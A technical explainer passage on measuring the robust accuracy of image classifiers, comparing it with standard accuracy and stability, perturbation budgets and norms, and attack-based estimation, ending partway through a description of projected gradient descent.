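# Robust accuracy: how it is measured, how it relates to standard accuracy, and whether it means reliability

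## What standard accuracy, stability and robust accuracy each measure

Robust accuracy measures how often a machine-learning classifier gives the right answer when its inputs may have been altered. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Its developers evaluate it on a test set, a collection of inputs with known correct labels that they normally keep out of training. Standard accuracy is the share of those inputs that the classifier labels correctly when they are unaltered. Papers also call it clean, natural or benign accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share that the classifier labels correctly under every change in a stated perturbation set, such as every way of making each pixel a little lighter or darker.

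Researchers measure robust accuracy because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ slightly from ordinary ones and that a classifier gets wrong. Interest in them grew sharply after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found pairs of images that a person could not tell apart but that classifiers labelled differently (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, 2018). *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports on an ordinary image network that correctly labels 94.78% of its test photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its robust accuracy is 0% when each pixel may change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, a change people often cannot see.

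A third figure, stability, is easy to mistake for robust accuracy. Stability is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same under every allowed change, whether or not that label is right. (The word has another use in statistics, where an algorithm is stable if small changes to its *training* data make little difference to its output; *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024) starts from that sense.)

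### Ten photographs

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to an input $x$, $y$ for the correct label, and $P(x)$ for the set of all allowed versions of $x$. The sign $\#$ counts the inputs that meet a condition. For a test set of $n$ inputs:

$$\text{standard accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}$$

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x') = f(x_i) \text{ for every } x' \in P(x_i)\}$$

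$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in P(x_i)\}$$

The last formula follows Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark that ranks classifiers by robust accuracy. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, consider cases such as malware that an attacker edits until a filter passes it as harmless. They define a classifier as robust on an input if it labels that input correctly and is also stable on it. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the same two-part definition. This definition and the formula pick out the same inputs, provided that "no change" counts as an allowed change, because both then require the correct label for the unaltered input and every altered version of it.

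Suppose a tester has a test set of ten photographs and knows how the classifier would label each one under every allowed change. Real testers don't know this, which is why measuring robust accuracy is a specialized task. The classifier labels nine of the ten photographs correctly. Six of those nine keep their correct label under every allowed change, while each of the other three gets a wrong label under at least one. The tenth photograph shows a cat, but the classifier labels it "dog", both unchanged and under every allowed change.

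Standard accuracy is 9/10, or 90%. Robust accuracy is 6/10, or 60%. Stability is 7/10, or 70%, because it also includes the cat, which the classifier consistently gets wrong. Stability counts consistent predictions whether or not they are correct.

Standard accuracy, stability and robust accuracy are each a share of one particular test set, and a different sample from the same source can give quite a different share. Calzavara and colleagues show this with a small decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input's features. Its robust accuracy is 0.7 on one small test set and 0.4 on a second whose points lie close to those of the first, because more of the second set's points happen to fall near a boundary where the tree's prediction changes. They propose a stricter measure, resilience, which counts an input only if the classifier is robust on it and also stable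 on every neighbouring input that the tester might have drawn instead. Resilience is 0.4 on both test sets. It can never exceed robust accuracy, and it requires proving much more, because there are infinitely many neighbouring inputs.

### Where the failures come from

Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, so 40% in the example. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts:

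$$\text{robust error} = \text{standard error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Standard error, also called natural error, is the share of unchanged inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie so near the decision boundary, where the predicted label switches, that an allowed change can move them across it.

The proof sorts the inputs on which the classifier fails under at least one allowed change into two groups. If the classifier gets the unaltered input wrong, the input counts toward standard error. If it gets the unaltered input right but some altered version wrong, the input counts toward boundary error. Each of these inputs belongs to exactly one group. For the ten photographs, the sum is 4/10 = 1/10 + 3/10. Zhang and colleagues state the result for two labels, but the same counting works for any number of labels.

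Boundary error cannot be negative, so robust error is never smaller than standard error, and robust accuracy never exceeds standard accuracy. The two accuracies are equal when the allowed change has size zero.

This ceiling depends on "no change" being one of the allowed changes. Suppose a tester instead replaces each photograph with a brightened copy and scores only the copies. If the misclassified cat was sitting in a dim room, the classifier may well recognise it in the brighter copy, and accuracy on the copies can exceed 90%. That accuracy is not a worst-case figure. A worst-case test that includes the original photograph counts the cat as a failure even if the classifier labels an altered version correctly.

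The split is useful because the two parts call for different repairs. A classifier with a standard accuracy of 60% and no boundary error has the same robust accuracy, 60%, as the one in the example, so robust accuracy alone does not distinguish them. The first is mediocre, but no allowed change can make it worse, so its developers should work on its ordinary mistakes. The one in the example is good on unchanged inputs, but allowed changes can make some of its correct answers wrong.

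Boundary error is easy to confuse with instability, which is one minus stability. Both are 30% in the example, but only because the cat's label never changes. If an allowed change turned that label from "dog" to "horse", instability would rise to 40% while boundary error stayed at 30%.

Robust accuracy can't be computed from standard accuracy and stability alone. If a classifier is right on 90% of inputs and stable on 70%, it is both right and stable on between 60% (90 + 70 − 100) and 70% of them. The figure is higher when more of the wrong answers are also unstable. Multiplying the two rates gives 63%, which would be correct only if mistakes and changes of label were independent. There is little reason to expect that, since inputs near a border between classes are plausibly both easier to get wrong and easier to flip to another label.

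### The classifier that always answers "dog"

A program that answers "dog" to every photograph has perfect stability, because no change to a photograph alters its answer. On a test set with equal numbers of pictures from ten classes, one of them dogs, its standard accuracy is 10%. Its robust accuracy is also 10%, because it gets only the dog pictures right and no change to them can make it answer differently. Calzavara and colleagues use a constant classifier like this to explain why stability is not enough, and *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) repeats the point, noting that such a classifier is stable against every attacker but has no predictive power.

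In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) define the robustness radius of an input as the shortest distance from it to any input that the classifier labels differently. Only a constant classifier can keep this radius above some positive minimum everywhere, because a classifier that uses two labels has a border between them, and inputs near the border have a radius near zero. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the share of inputs drawn from the real data on which the classifier is correct and has a large enough radius. They call this share astuteness, which is another name for robust accuracy.

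Robust accuracy requires answers to be correct as well as stable, so a classifier that always answers "dog" scores poorly when there are ten classes. But a constant classifier can still have higher robust accuracy than one with perfect standard accuracy. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. The line is divided into narrow strips whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive, and each strip is exactly as wide as the largest allowed change, $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a standard accuracy of 100%, but its robust accuracy is 0% because every point is within reach of a strip with the opposite label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard accuracy of 50%, and its robust accuracy is also 50% because its answer never changes.

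The perfect classifier fails here because it changes its answer to "positive" when a point moves from a negative strip into a positive one, even though "positive" is now correct. Whether this should count as an error depends on what the tester compares the new answer with.

### What counts as the right answer after a change

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, sets out three rules for scoring a changed input and warns that researchers mix them up and then contradict one another needlessly. The taxonomy comes from Diochnos and colleagues. Let $x'$ be the changed version of $x$, and let $c(x)$ be the true label of an input.

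- Against the original label: the classifier passes if $f(x') = c(x)$. Liu calls the resulting score corrupted-instance robustness accuracy.
- Against the classifier's own first prediction: it passes if $f(x') = f(x)$. This gives prediction-change robustness.
- Against the true label of the changed input: it passes if $f(x') = c(x')$. This gives error-region robustness accuracy, after the "error region", the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

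Liu defines these rules for one given change to each input. A worst-case measure counts an input only if the classifier satisfies the rule under every allowed change. The first rule then gives robust accuracy, the second gives stability, and the third gives a measure that hardly anyone reports.

The rules differ about as much as they can on the striped line. Zhang and colleagues give the first two rows below as error rates, and the other two follow from the same construction.

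| How the tester scores | Perfect classifier | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged inputs only | 100% | 50% |
| Changed input against its original label | 0% | 50% |
| Changed input against the first prediction | 0% | 100% |
| Changed input against its own true label | 100% | 0% |

The last row depends on whether an input can be pushed into the classifier's error region. A perfect classifier has no such region. The constant classifier is wrong on every negative point, and every positive point has a negative one within reach.

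The stripes on a line are an artificial example, and in many real cases the three rules nearly coincide. Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions under which they give the same result. The classifier must be right about the unaltered inputs, and the allowed changes must be too small to alter the true label. When both hold, $f(x)$, $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ are the same label, so the tester can use any of them. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, regard both conditions as roughly true of accurate image classifiers under small changes. Suppose the ten photographs satisfy the second condition. They break the first, because the classifier mislabels the unaltered cat. The score is 6/10 against original or true labels and 7/10 against first predictions.

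When the second condition fails, a classifier can appear much more robust when scored against its own first prediction than when scored against the truth. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs that are random strings of zeros and ones. The true rule and the learnt rule each answer yes only if every position on a certain list holds a one. Robustness is the average number of positions an attacker has to flip to cause a failure. As an example of what their theorems imply, suppose that the true rule lists 5 positions and the learnt rule lists 100. Scored against its own first prediction, the learnt rule has a robustness of 50 flips, because about half of its 100 positions hold zeros and all of those must become ones before its answer changes from no to yes. Scored against the truth, its robustness is at most 6, because turning the few zeros among the true rule's 5 positions into ones makes the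 right answer yes while the learnt rule still answers no.

So the learnt rule scores very well on one measure and rather poorly on the other. Its high score, like the dog classifier's, comes from ignoring a change that ought to matter.

Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the true label of the changed input should be the default standard, with the other two as approximations when it is unknown. This seems right in principle, but the true label is nearly always unknown. A test set has labels for its own inputs but not for their countless altered versions, so the third score is usually impossible to measure, as both Liu and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) point out. Benchmarks deal with this by restricting the changes. Croce and colleagues rely on limits small enough that the true label should stay the same for every input in the set, and under that assumption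 the first and third rules agree. A published robust accuracy is therefore measured against the original labels, on the assumption that the permitted changes don't alter the true label. If that assumption is false for some inputs, correct answers on them are counted as errors.

### Rival names and different denominators

Authors use different names for these measures, and "robustness" by itself is the least consistent term. Wang and colleagues use it to mean stability, while Calzavara and colleagues use it to mean correctness and stability together. Liu uses "robustness accuracy" for the score against original labels in the body of the chapter, but for the score against first predictions in an appendix.

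The meaning of "adversarial accuracy" varies nearly as much. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) defines it over all the data, which makes it the same as robust accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) switches between the two terms within a single passage. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also divide by the whole test set. But the *Glossary* of HEART, an open-source software library for testing AI models under attack, defines robust accuracy as accuracy after an attack on all samples, and adversarial accuracy as accuracy after an attack on only the samples the model labelled correctly to begin with. For the ten photographs, robust accuracy is 6/10, or 60%. HEART's adversarial accuracy is 6/9, or about 67%, because it excludes the cat, which the model mislabelled before the attack.

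HEART's definitions are clear enough, but its advice to compare adversarial accuracy with clean accuracy is doubtful, because the two are shares of different totals. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* says that the drop from clean accuracy to either robust or adversarial accuracy indicates how well a model withstands an attack. In the example, the drop to robust accuracy is 30 points, which equals the boundary error. The drop to adversarial accuracy is 90% minus 67%, or 23 points, but it subtracts a share of nine photographs from a share of ten. If the classifier improved until no allowed change flipped any prediction, adversarial accuracy would be 100% and clean accuracy would still be 90%, so the "drop" would be minus 10 points. Adversarial accuracy should instead be compared with 100%.

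That comparison gives the attack success rate, the share of initially correct inputs that an attack manages to flip, which is 3/9 or about 33% here. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, lists "fooling rate" and "error rate" as other names for the same fraction. The last of these is asking for trouble, given that the robust error of the same classifier is 40%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write down the link between the figures:

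$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{standard accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

In the example, that is 0.9 × 6/9 = 0.6. This product is always exact, unlike the product of standard accuracy and stability, because its second factor is a share of only the inputs the model gets right.

The formula also shows that attack success rate doesn't account for standard accuracy. Suppose a classifier has a standard accuracy of 50%, and an attack can flip only a tenth of its correct predictions. Its attack success rate is 10%, less than a third of the example's, but its robust accuracy is also lower, at 45% compared with 60%. Attack success rate is a sensible way to grade an attack, but it makes classifiers with low standard accuracy look better than they are.

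Attack success rate also has a second meaning. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) define it as the share of *all* inputs whose predicted label changes, whether the original prediction was right or wrong, so that the measure does not depend on how good the model was before the attack. For the ten photographs that is 3/10, which is one minus stability. They note that for a model with a standard accuracy of 100% it equals one minus robust accuracy. For a less accurate model the two can differ. Here the attack success rate is 30%, while one minus robust accuracy is 40%.

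| Count | Value | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 90% | standard, clean, natural or benign accuracy |
| 7/10 | 70% | stability; "robustness" in Wang and colleagues |
| 6/10 | 60% | robust accuracy; astuteness; "adversarial accuracy" in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues; "robustness" in Calzavara and colleagues |
| 6/9 | 67% | "adversarial accuracy" in HEART |
| 4/10 | 40% | robust error |
| 3/9 | 33% | attack success rate; fooling rate; "error rate" |
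| 3/10 | 30% | boundary error; "attack success rate" in Djilani and colleagues |

The two entries in the last row match only because the cat keeps its wrong label.

Inputs like the cat, which the classifier gets wrong even without an attack, also make the attack success rate harder to estimate. Sometimes a tester has only the attacked images and must estimate the rate by comparing accuracy on them with accuracy on a similar clean set. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested this method on 684 combinations of 36 models and 19 attacks and found that its estimates were too low by 3.09 percentage points on average. This happens because some images that are misclassified at first are classified correctly under attack, which raises accuracy on the attacked set. If the attack that flipped the other three images had also made the classifier label the cat correctly,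 accuracy on the attacked images would be 7/10. Robust accuracy would still be 6/10, since the classifier gets the unaltered photograph wrong.

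## Choosing which changes to the input count

A robust accuracy figure can be interpreted only alongside its perturbation set, the changes to the input that the attacker is allowed to make. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked one network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs three times, varying only which changes were allowed, and got robust accuracies of 66.5%, 64.2% and 9.1%. Anyone who measures robust accuracy has to choose the type of change, how to measure its size, the largest size to allow, and how much the attacker knows about the classifier.

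### The type of change and the measure of its size

Most published figures concern additive changes, in which the attacker adds a small positive or negative amount to each number that makes up the image. Croce and colleagues list other types that researchers are developing to match human perception better, including spatial changes such as rotations, changes of colour, and changes to a neural network's internal encoding of the image. The type matters because a person may barely notice that a photograph has turned by three degrees, although nearly every pixel has a new value. A test of small additive changes leaves that rotation out altogether. (Blur, fog and other natural corruptions have no attacker behind them, and testers score them separately.)

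For additive changes, the tester needs one number for the size of the whole change. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values. Researchers usually scale these to run from 0 to 1, so one brightness level is 1/255. Write $\delta_j$ for the change to value $j$. The two most common measures are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

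The ℓ∞ distance ("ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance in 3,072 dimensions. Two less common distances are ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and ℓ0, which counts how many values changed.

Suppose an attacker changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or about 0.031. The ℓ∞ distance is then 8/255, which is the usual ℓ∞ budget for this dataset. The ℓ2 distance is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is roughly three and a half times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

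| Measure | Size when all 3,072 values change by 8/255 | Usual CIFAR-10 budget |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 12 |
| ℓ0 | 3,072 | none established |

The ℓ2 test permits some changes that the ℓ∞ test forbids, so it isn't simply easier. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can use all of it to move one value across half the brightness range, about 16 times as far as the ℓ∞ test permits. Spread evenly, the same budget changes each value by only 2.3 brightness levels. The contrast is even greater with the ℓ1 budget of 12, which is enough to turn four black pixels white or to change every value by about one level. None of these perturbation sets contains another, so a classifier can do well on one test and badly on another.

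### How large a change to allow

For the public rankings in RobustBench, Croce and colleagues use limits from earlier work, which are 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Papers agree less on other limits. Scionis and colleagues pair the 4/255 limit on ImageNet with budgets of 3.0 for ℓ2 and 40 for ℓ1, while *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which covers six datasets, pairs 4/255 with 2.0 and 75, so "ℓ1 robust accuracy" can refer to quite different tests in different papers.

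A single budget also hides how quickly a classifier gets worse. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong on $x$, with $d(x) = 0$ if it is wrong already. Robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is then

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : d(x_i) > \varepsilon\}$$

The curve of robust accuracy against the budget $\varepsilon$ starts at standard accuracy when $\varepsilon = 0$ and never rises as $\varepsilon$ grows. The curves of two classifiers may cross, in which case the better one depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Some of that movement is unavoidable, since the ranking near a budget of zero is a ranking by standard accuracy. Under ℓ∞, they show only one pair of networks that changed places at budgets above the usual one.

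Developers also have to choose a budget for adversarial training, the usual way to make a network more robust, in which they train it on inputs altered to make it fail. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares networks trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 and finds that robustness at one budget does not transfer to another. Training at a small budget therefore probably won't protect a network against larger changes.

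### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy by definition covers every allowed change, so the attacker's knowledge does not affect the true figure. It does affect the measured figure, because testers look for failures by attacking the classifier. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's inner workings and can use them to guide the search, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs and will often miss changes that would have worked.

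Croce and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier. A purely black-box test measures only how often the classifier withstands an attacker with far less information. That may be what a company wants to know if it keeps its model secret. But the company shouldn't present the result beside white-box figures as though they measured the same thing, and it would have to revise the figure if the model leaked.

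### Changes that alter the right answer

Scoring against the original label is fair only if no allowed change alters the true label, and no simple distance measure guarantees this for photographs. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 distance of 19. They also added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the original photograph, and it was imperceptible. An ℓ2 limit that allows this noise therefore also allows the pineapple, which changes the true label.

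A better distance measure would be hard to find. Ideally, it would always place images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labeled image.

If the budget is too large, a classifier can score well by keeping the same label even when a change to the input alters the correct one. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used a network that other researchers had proved to have a robust accuracy of at least 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. Staying within that budget, they automatically altered 100 test digits, pushing each towards a digit of another class, and asked people to label the results. The network gave the original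 label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's labels only 63% of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and on those the match was 12%, about the same as guessing. The proof was correct, but the perturbation set included pictures of other digits, and the network had learnt to give them the original label.

Adversarial training made networks more likely to miss changes that really altered a digit's class. An ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of the digits whose class had really changed after automatic alteration within a budget of 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none. This harm also extended to changes larger than the training budget, where adversarial training adds little robustness. A network trained at 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4, but one trained at only 0.2 already missed more real changes of 0.3 and above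 than an ordinary network did.

A budget of 0.4 is 40% of the way from black to white. The usual CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255, is only about 3%, and it seems to leave most attacked images recognizable, but not all. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, failing on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label the attacked versions of those 2,629 images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

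By this rule, 727 of the images no longer fitted their labels. Some showed nothing clear, and for 39% of them, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out the 727 raises robust accuracy to 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%. The study is small, its labellers came from the researchers' own team, and removing images only from the failures can only raise the score. I would not rely on the exact figure, but an error of several points is plausible at the field's most common budget.

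### Two ways to leave out unfair changes

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, deal with the problem by changing the definition. They introduce a reference classifier $g$, which for photographs would be human vision, and count a change against the classifier $f$ only if $g$ gives the altered input the same label as before. Their adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which

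$$f(x) = g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta) \neq g(x) \ \text{ for some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } g(x+\delta) = g(x)$$

When $g$ gives the correct labels, this risk is the boundary error from the earlier split, minus the cases where the true label changed. On the striped line, the perfect classifier's adversarial risk is zero, because every move that changes its prediction also changes the true label.

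Suggala and colleagues prove more generally that if the classifier $g$ has the lowest possible standard error, then so does any classifier that minimises standard error plus a multiple of adversarial risk, so the two goals do not conflict. Under the ordinary definition of adversarial risk, the same holds if $g$'s answer never changes within distance $\varepsilon$ of any input. They checked this with points in two squares, two units apart, and random labels that no classifier could predict with less than 30% error. Training with ℓ∞ budgets up to 1 kept the error at 30%, while larger budgets could raise it.

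The new definition is hard to apply in practice because it requires $g$'s label for every altered image, and there are too many to show to people. It also doesn't catch the failure that Tramèr and colleagues found. If an attacker turns a 3 into a 5 and the network still outputs "3", the case is excluded because the true label changed, so the network is not penalized for ignoring a real change.

In *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, Kim, Parviainen and Malde avoid needing a reference classifier. They let the attacker move an input by up to $\varepsilon$, but only while it stays closer to its starting point than to any other point in the data set. The region closer to one point than to all others is called that point's Voronoi cell.

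Suppose a point of class A is at (1, 1), a point of class B is at (2, 1), and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. In the usual test, the attacker can move either point onto the other, so no classifier can be robust on both. Under the Voronoi rule, the attacker must stop before the line halfway between them, so a classifier that changes its answer at that line gets both right. The rule changes nothing when the budget is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points. As the budget grows without limit, the best classifier on the data is the one that gives each input the label of its nearest data point.

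That last result suggests why the proposal works better for points on a plane than for photographs. The goldfinch photograph with the pineapple in it is almost certainly closer to the original than to any other photograph in ImageNet, so the correct answer under the rule would still be "goldfinch". The cells also depend on the data set, since adding photographs shrinks them and makes the test easier for those already there.

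### The worst change or a random one

Robust accuracy fails an input if even one allowed change causes an error, however rare that change is. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose tolerating a small share of failures. The tester picks a probability distribution over the allowed changes, for example one that makes them all equally likely, and works out the chance that the classifier is right after a random draw:

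$$p(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\,[f(x+\delta) = y]$$

Probabilistic accuracy at tolerance $\tau$ is the share of inputs for which this chance is high enough:

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : p(x_i) \ge 1 - \tau\}$$

With $\tau = 0.01$, an input passes if at most 1% of random changes cause an error. Robey and colleagues compared their training method, PRL, with an adversarial training method called DALE on CIFAR-10, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

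| Score | PRL | DALE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 93.82% | 84.83% |
| Average accuracy under random changes | 93.77% | 84.69% |
| ProbAcc(0.01) | 88.55% | 82.90% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.71% | 50.02% |

PRL does best on the first three rows and fails almost completely on the last, although every row uses the same perturbation set. A simple calculation makes the gap less surprising. A classifier could add up the 3,072 values of an image, each weighted by +1 or −1, and compare the total with a threshold. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the total by about 96. If each value instead moves by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255, most of the movements cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 1.

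Which score to use depends on whether someone is choosing the change. A spammer who can try many versions of an image will look for the rare one that works, so the worst case matters. With random sensor noise, a failure that occurs once in a billion draws may be tolerable, but the tester has to justify the choice of noise distribution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 models. On images the network had classified correctly, noise of radius 0.1 left it correct with an average probability of 61.65% when the noise was uniform but only 43.24% when it was Laplace.

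Zhang, Wang and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training usually beats methods designed for probabilistic robustness, even on probabilistic scores. This conclusion depends partly on which images are counted. They count only images that the network classified correctly before any change, and they criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including the others. By their measure, at a tolerance of 0.01 and a radius of 0.03, a standard adversarially trained network scores 98.01% and an ordinary one 89.82%. But the first network has a standard accuracy of only 83.83%, against 94.85% for the second. Multiplying each network's score by its standard accuracy gives 82.2% and 85.2% of the whole test set, so the ordinary network does better when all images are counted.

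The exclusion is meant to keep consistently wrong answers from counting as robust, but the formula above already treats them as failures.

### Whether robustness carries over

Developers usually train against one type of change, but attackers can use another. The table shows attack results from Scionis and colleagues for six CIFAR-10 networks at the usual budgets.

| Changes used in training | ℓ1 test | ℓ2 test | ℓ∞ test |
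|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (the network from the start of this section) | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| ℓ∞, ResNet-18 | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| ℓ2, ResNet-18 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The two ResNet-18 rows are the fairest to compare because those networks share a design and come from the same earlier paper. The one trained on ℓ∞ changes scores 13.5 points higher than the other on the ℓ∞ test but nearly 38 points lower on the ℓ1 test. A ranking by ℓ∞ robust accuracy alone would put it first without showing this weakness. Training on all three types of change at once gives more even results, but the network trained this way does no better on the ℓ∞ test than the one trained on ℓ1 alone.

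Robustness under one distance measure sometimes carries over to others. On ImageNet, three networks trained only against ℓ∞ changes rank near the top under all four distance measures, and one of them scores 51.3% on ℓ∞, 34.3% on ℓ2 and 40.9% on ℓ1. Another ImageNet network, also trained on ℓ∞, scores 29.5%, 1.4% and 1.7% on the same three measures. The changes used in training evidently don't determine on their own whether robustness carries over, so a tester has to measure it under each distance.

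Robustness carries over just as unevenly between types of change that these distances don't cover. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training against Gabor noise, which overlays striped patterns, also helped against additive changes and elastic distortions, but that training against attacks that work through JPEG compression reduced robustness to other types of attack.

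A tester can combine several types of change into one figure by counting an input as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all of them. The combined figure cannot exceed the lowest figure for any single type, so it is at most 9.1% for the network in the first row. Broader tests can be harder still. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark that ran nine attacks at 20 strengths against 16 models, and in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing.

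## Estimating robust accuracy by attacking the classifier

Once testers have chosen a perturbation set, they estimate robust accuracy by attacking the classifier. For each test image, they search for an allowed change that causes an error, and they count the images on which the search finds none. They cannot run the classifier on every allowed version of every image because there are too many. If brightness comes in whole levels, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, so one photograph can have 17^3,072 versions, a number with 3,780 digits. A fast way to compute the exact figure is also unlikely. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method stays fast as networks grow.

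### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If the search finds an allowed version of an image that the classifier gets wrong, the classifier is not robust on that image. Failing to find one doesn't prove robustness, because the search may have missed a harmful change. A tester can therefore count a fragile image as robust, but never the reverse, so the share of images that stay correct under attack (the empirical robust accuracy) is never lower than the true robust accuracy on those images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can.

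The classifier labels nine of the ten photographs correctly, but allowed changes can make it mislabel three of those nine, numbered here as images 1, 2 and 3. Attack A finds such changes for images 1 and 2, which leaves seven correct and gives a robust accuracy of 70%. Attack B finds them for images 2 and 3 and also gives 70%. A tester who runs both attacks, and counts an image only if it survives both, gets the true figure of 60%. If neither attack had found the harmful change to image 3, the combined figure would have been 70%, and the tester would have had no sign that it was too high.

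Write $A_j(x)$ for the altered version of $x$ that attack $j$ produces. With $k$ attacks,

$$\text{empirical robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(A_j(x_i)) = y_i \text{ for } j = 1,\dots,k\}$$

Adding an attack can lower this figure but can't raise it. Averaging over attacks is a mistake. The average for A and B is 70%, but an attacker who can use either one can reduce the classifier's accuracy to 60%. Croce and colleagues mention this kind of averaging among the known faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

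The empirical figure can be slightly or far above the true robust accuracy. The RobustBench leaderboard includes a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so the empirical figure is at most 0.4 points too high. For other networks, better attacks have lowered the measured accuracy by more than 30 points.

### Projected gradient descent

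The most widely used attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a number that shows how close the classifier is to making a mistake, usually the cross-entropy loss. A neural network gives each class a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. It is near zero when $p_y$ is close to 1, and it grows as $p_y$ falls.

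The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each value in the image increases. An attacker adjusts the image to raise the loss, without changing the internal weights that developers adjusted during training to lower it. For an ℓ∞ budget $\varepsilon$ and a step size $\alpha$, the attack runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
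2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by $\alpha$, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from where it began, or outside the range from black to white.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check the label.

In one line, with $x^0$ as the original image and $x^t$ as the image after $t$ steps,

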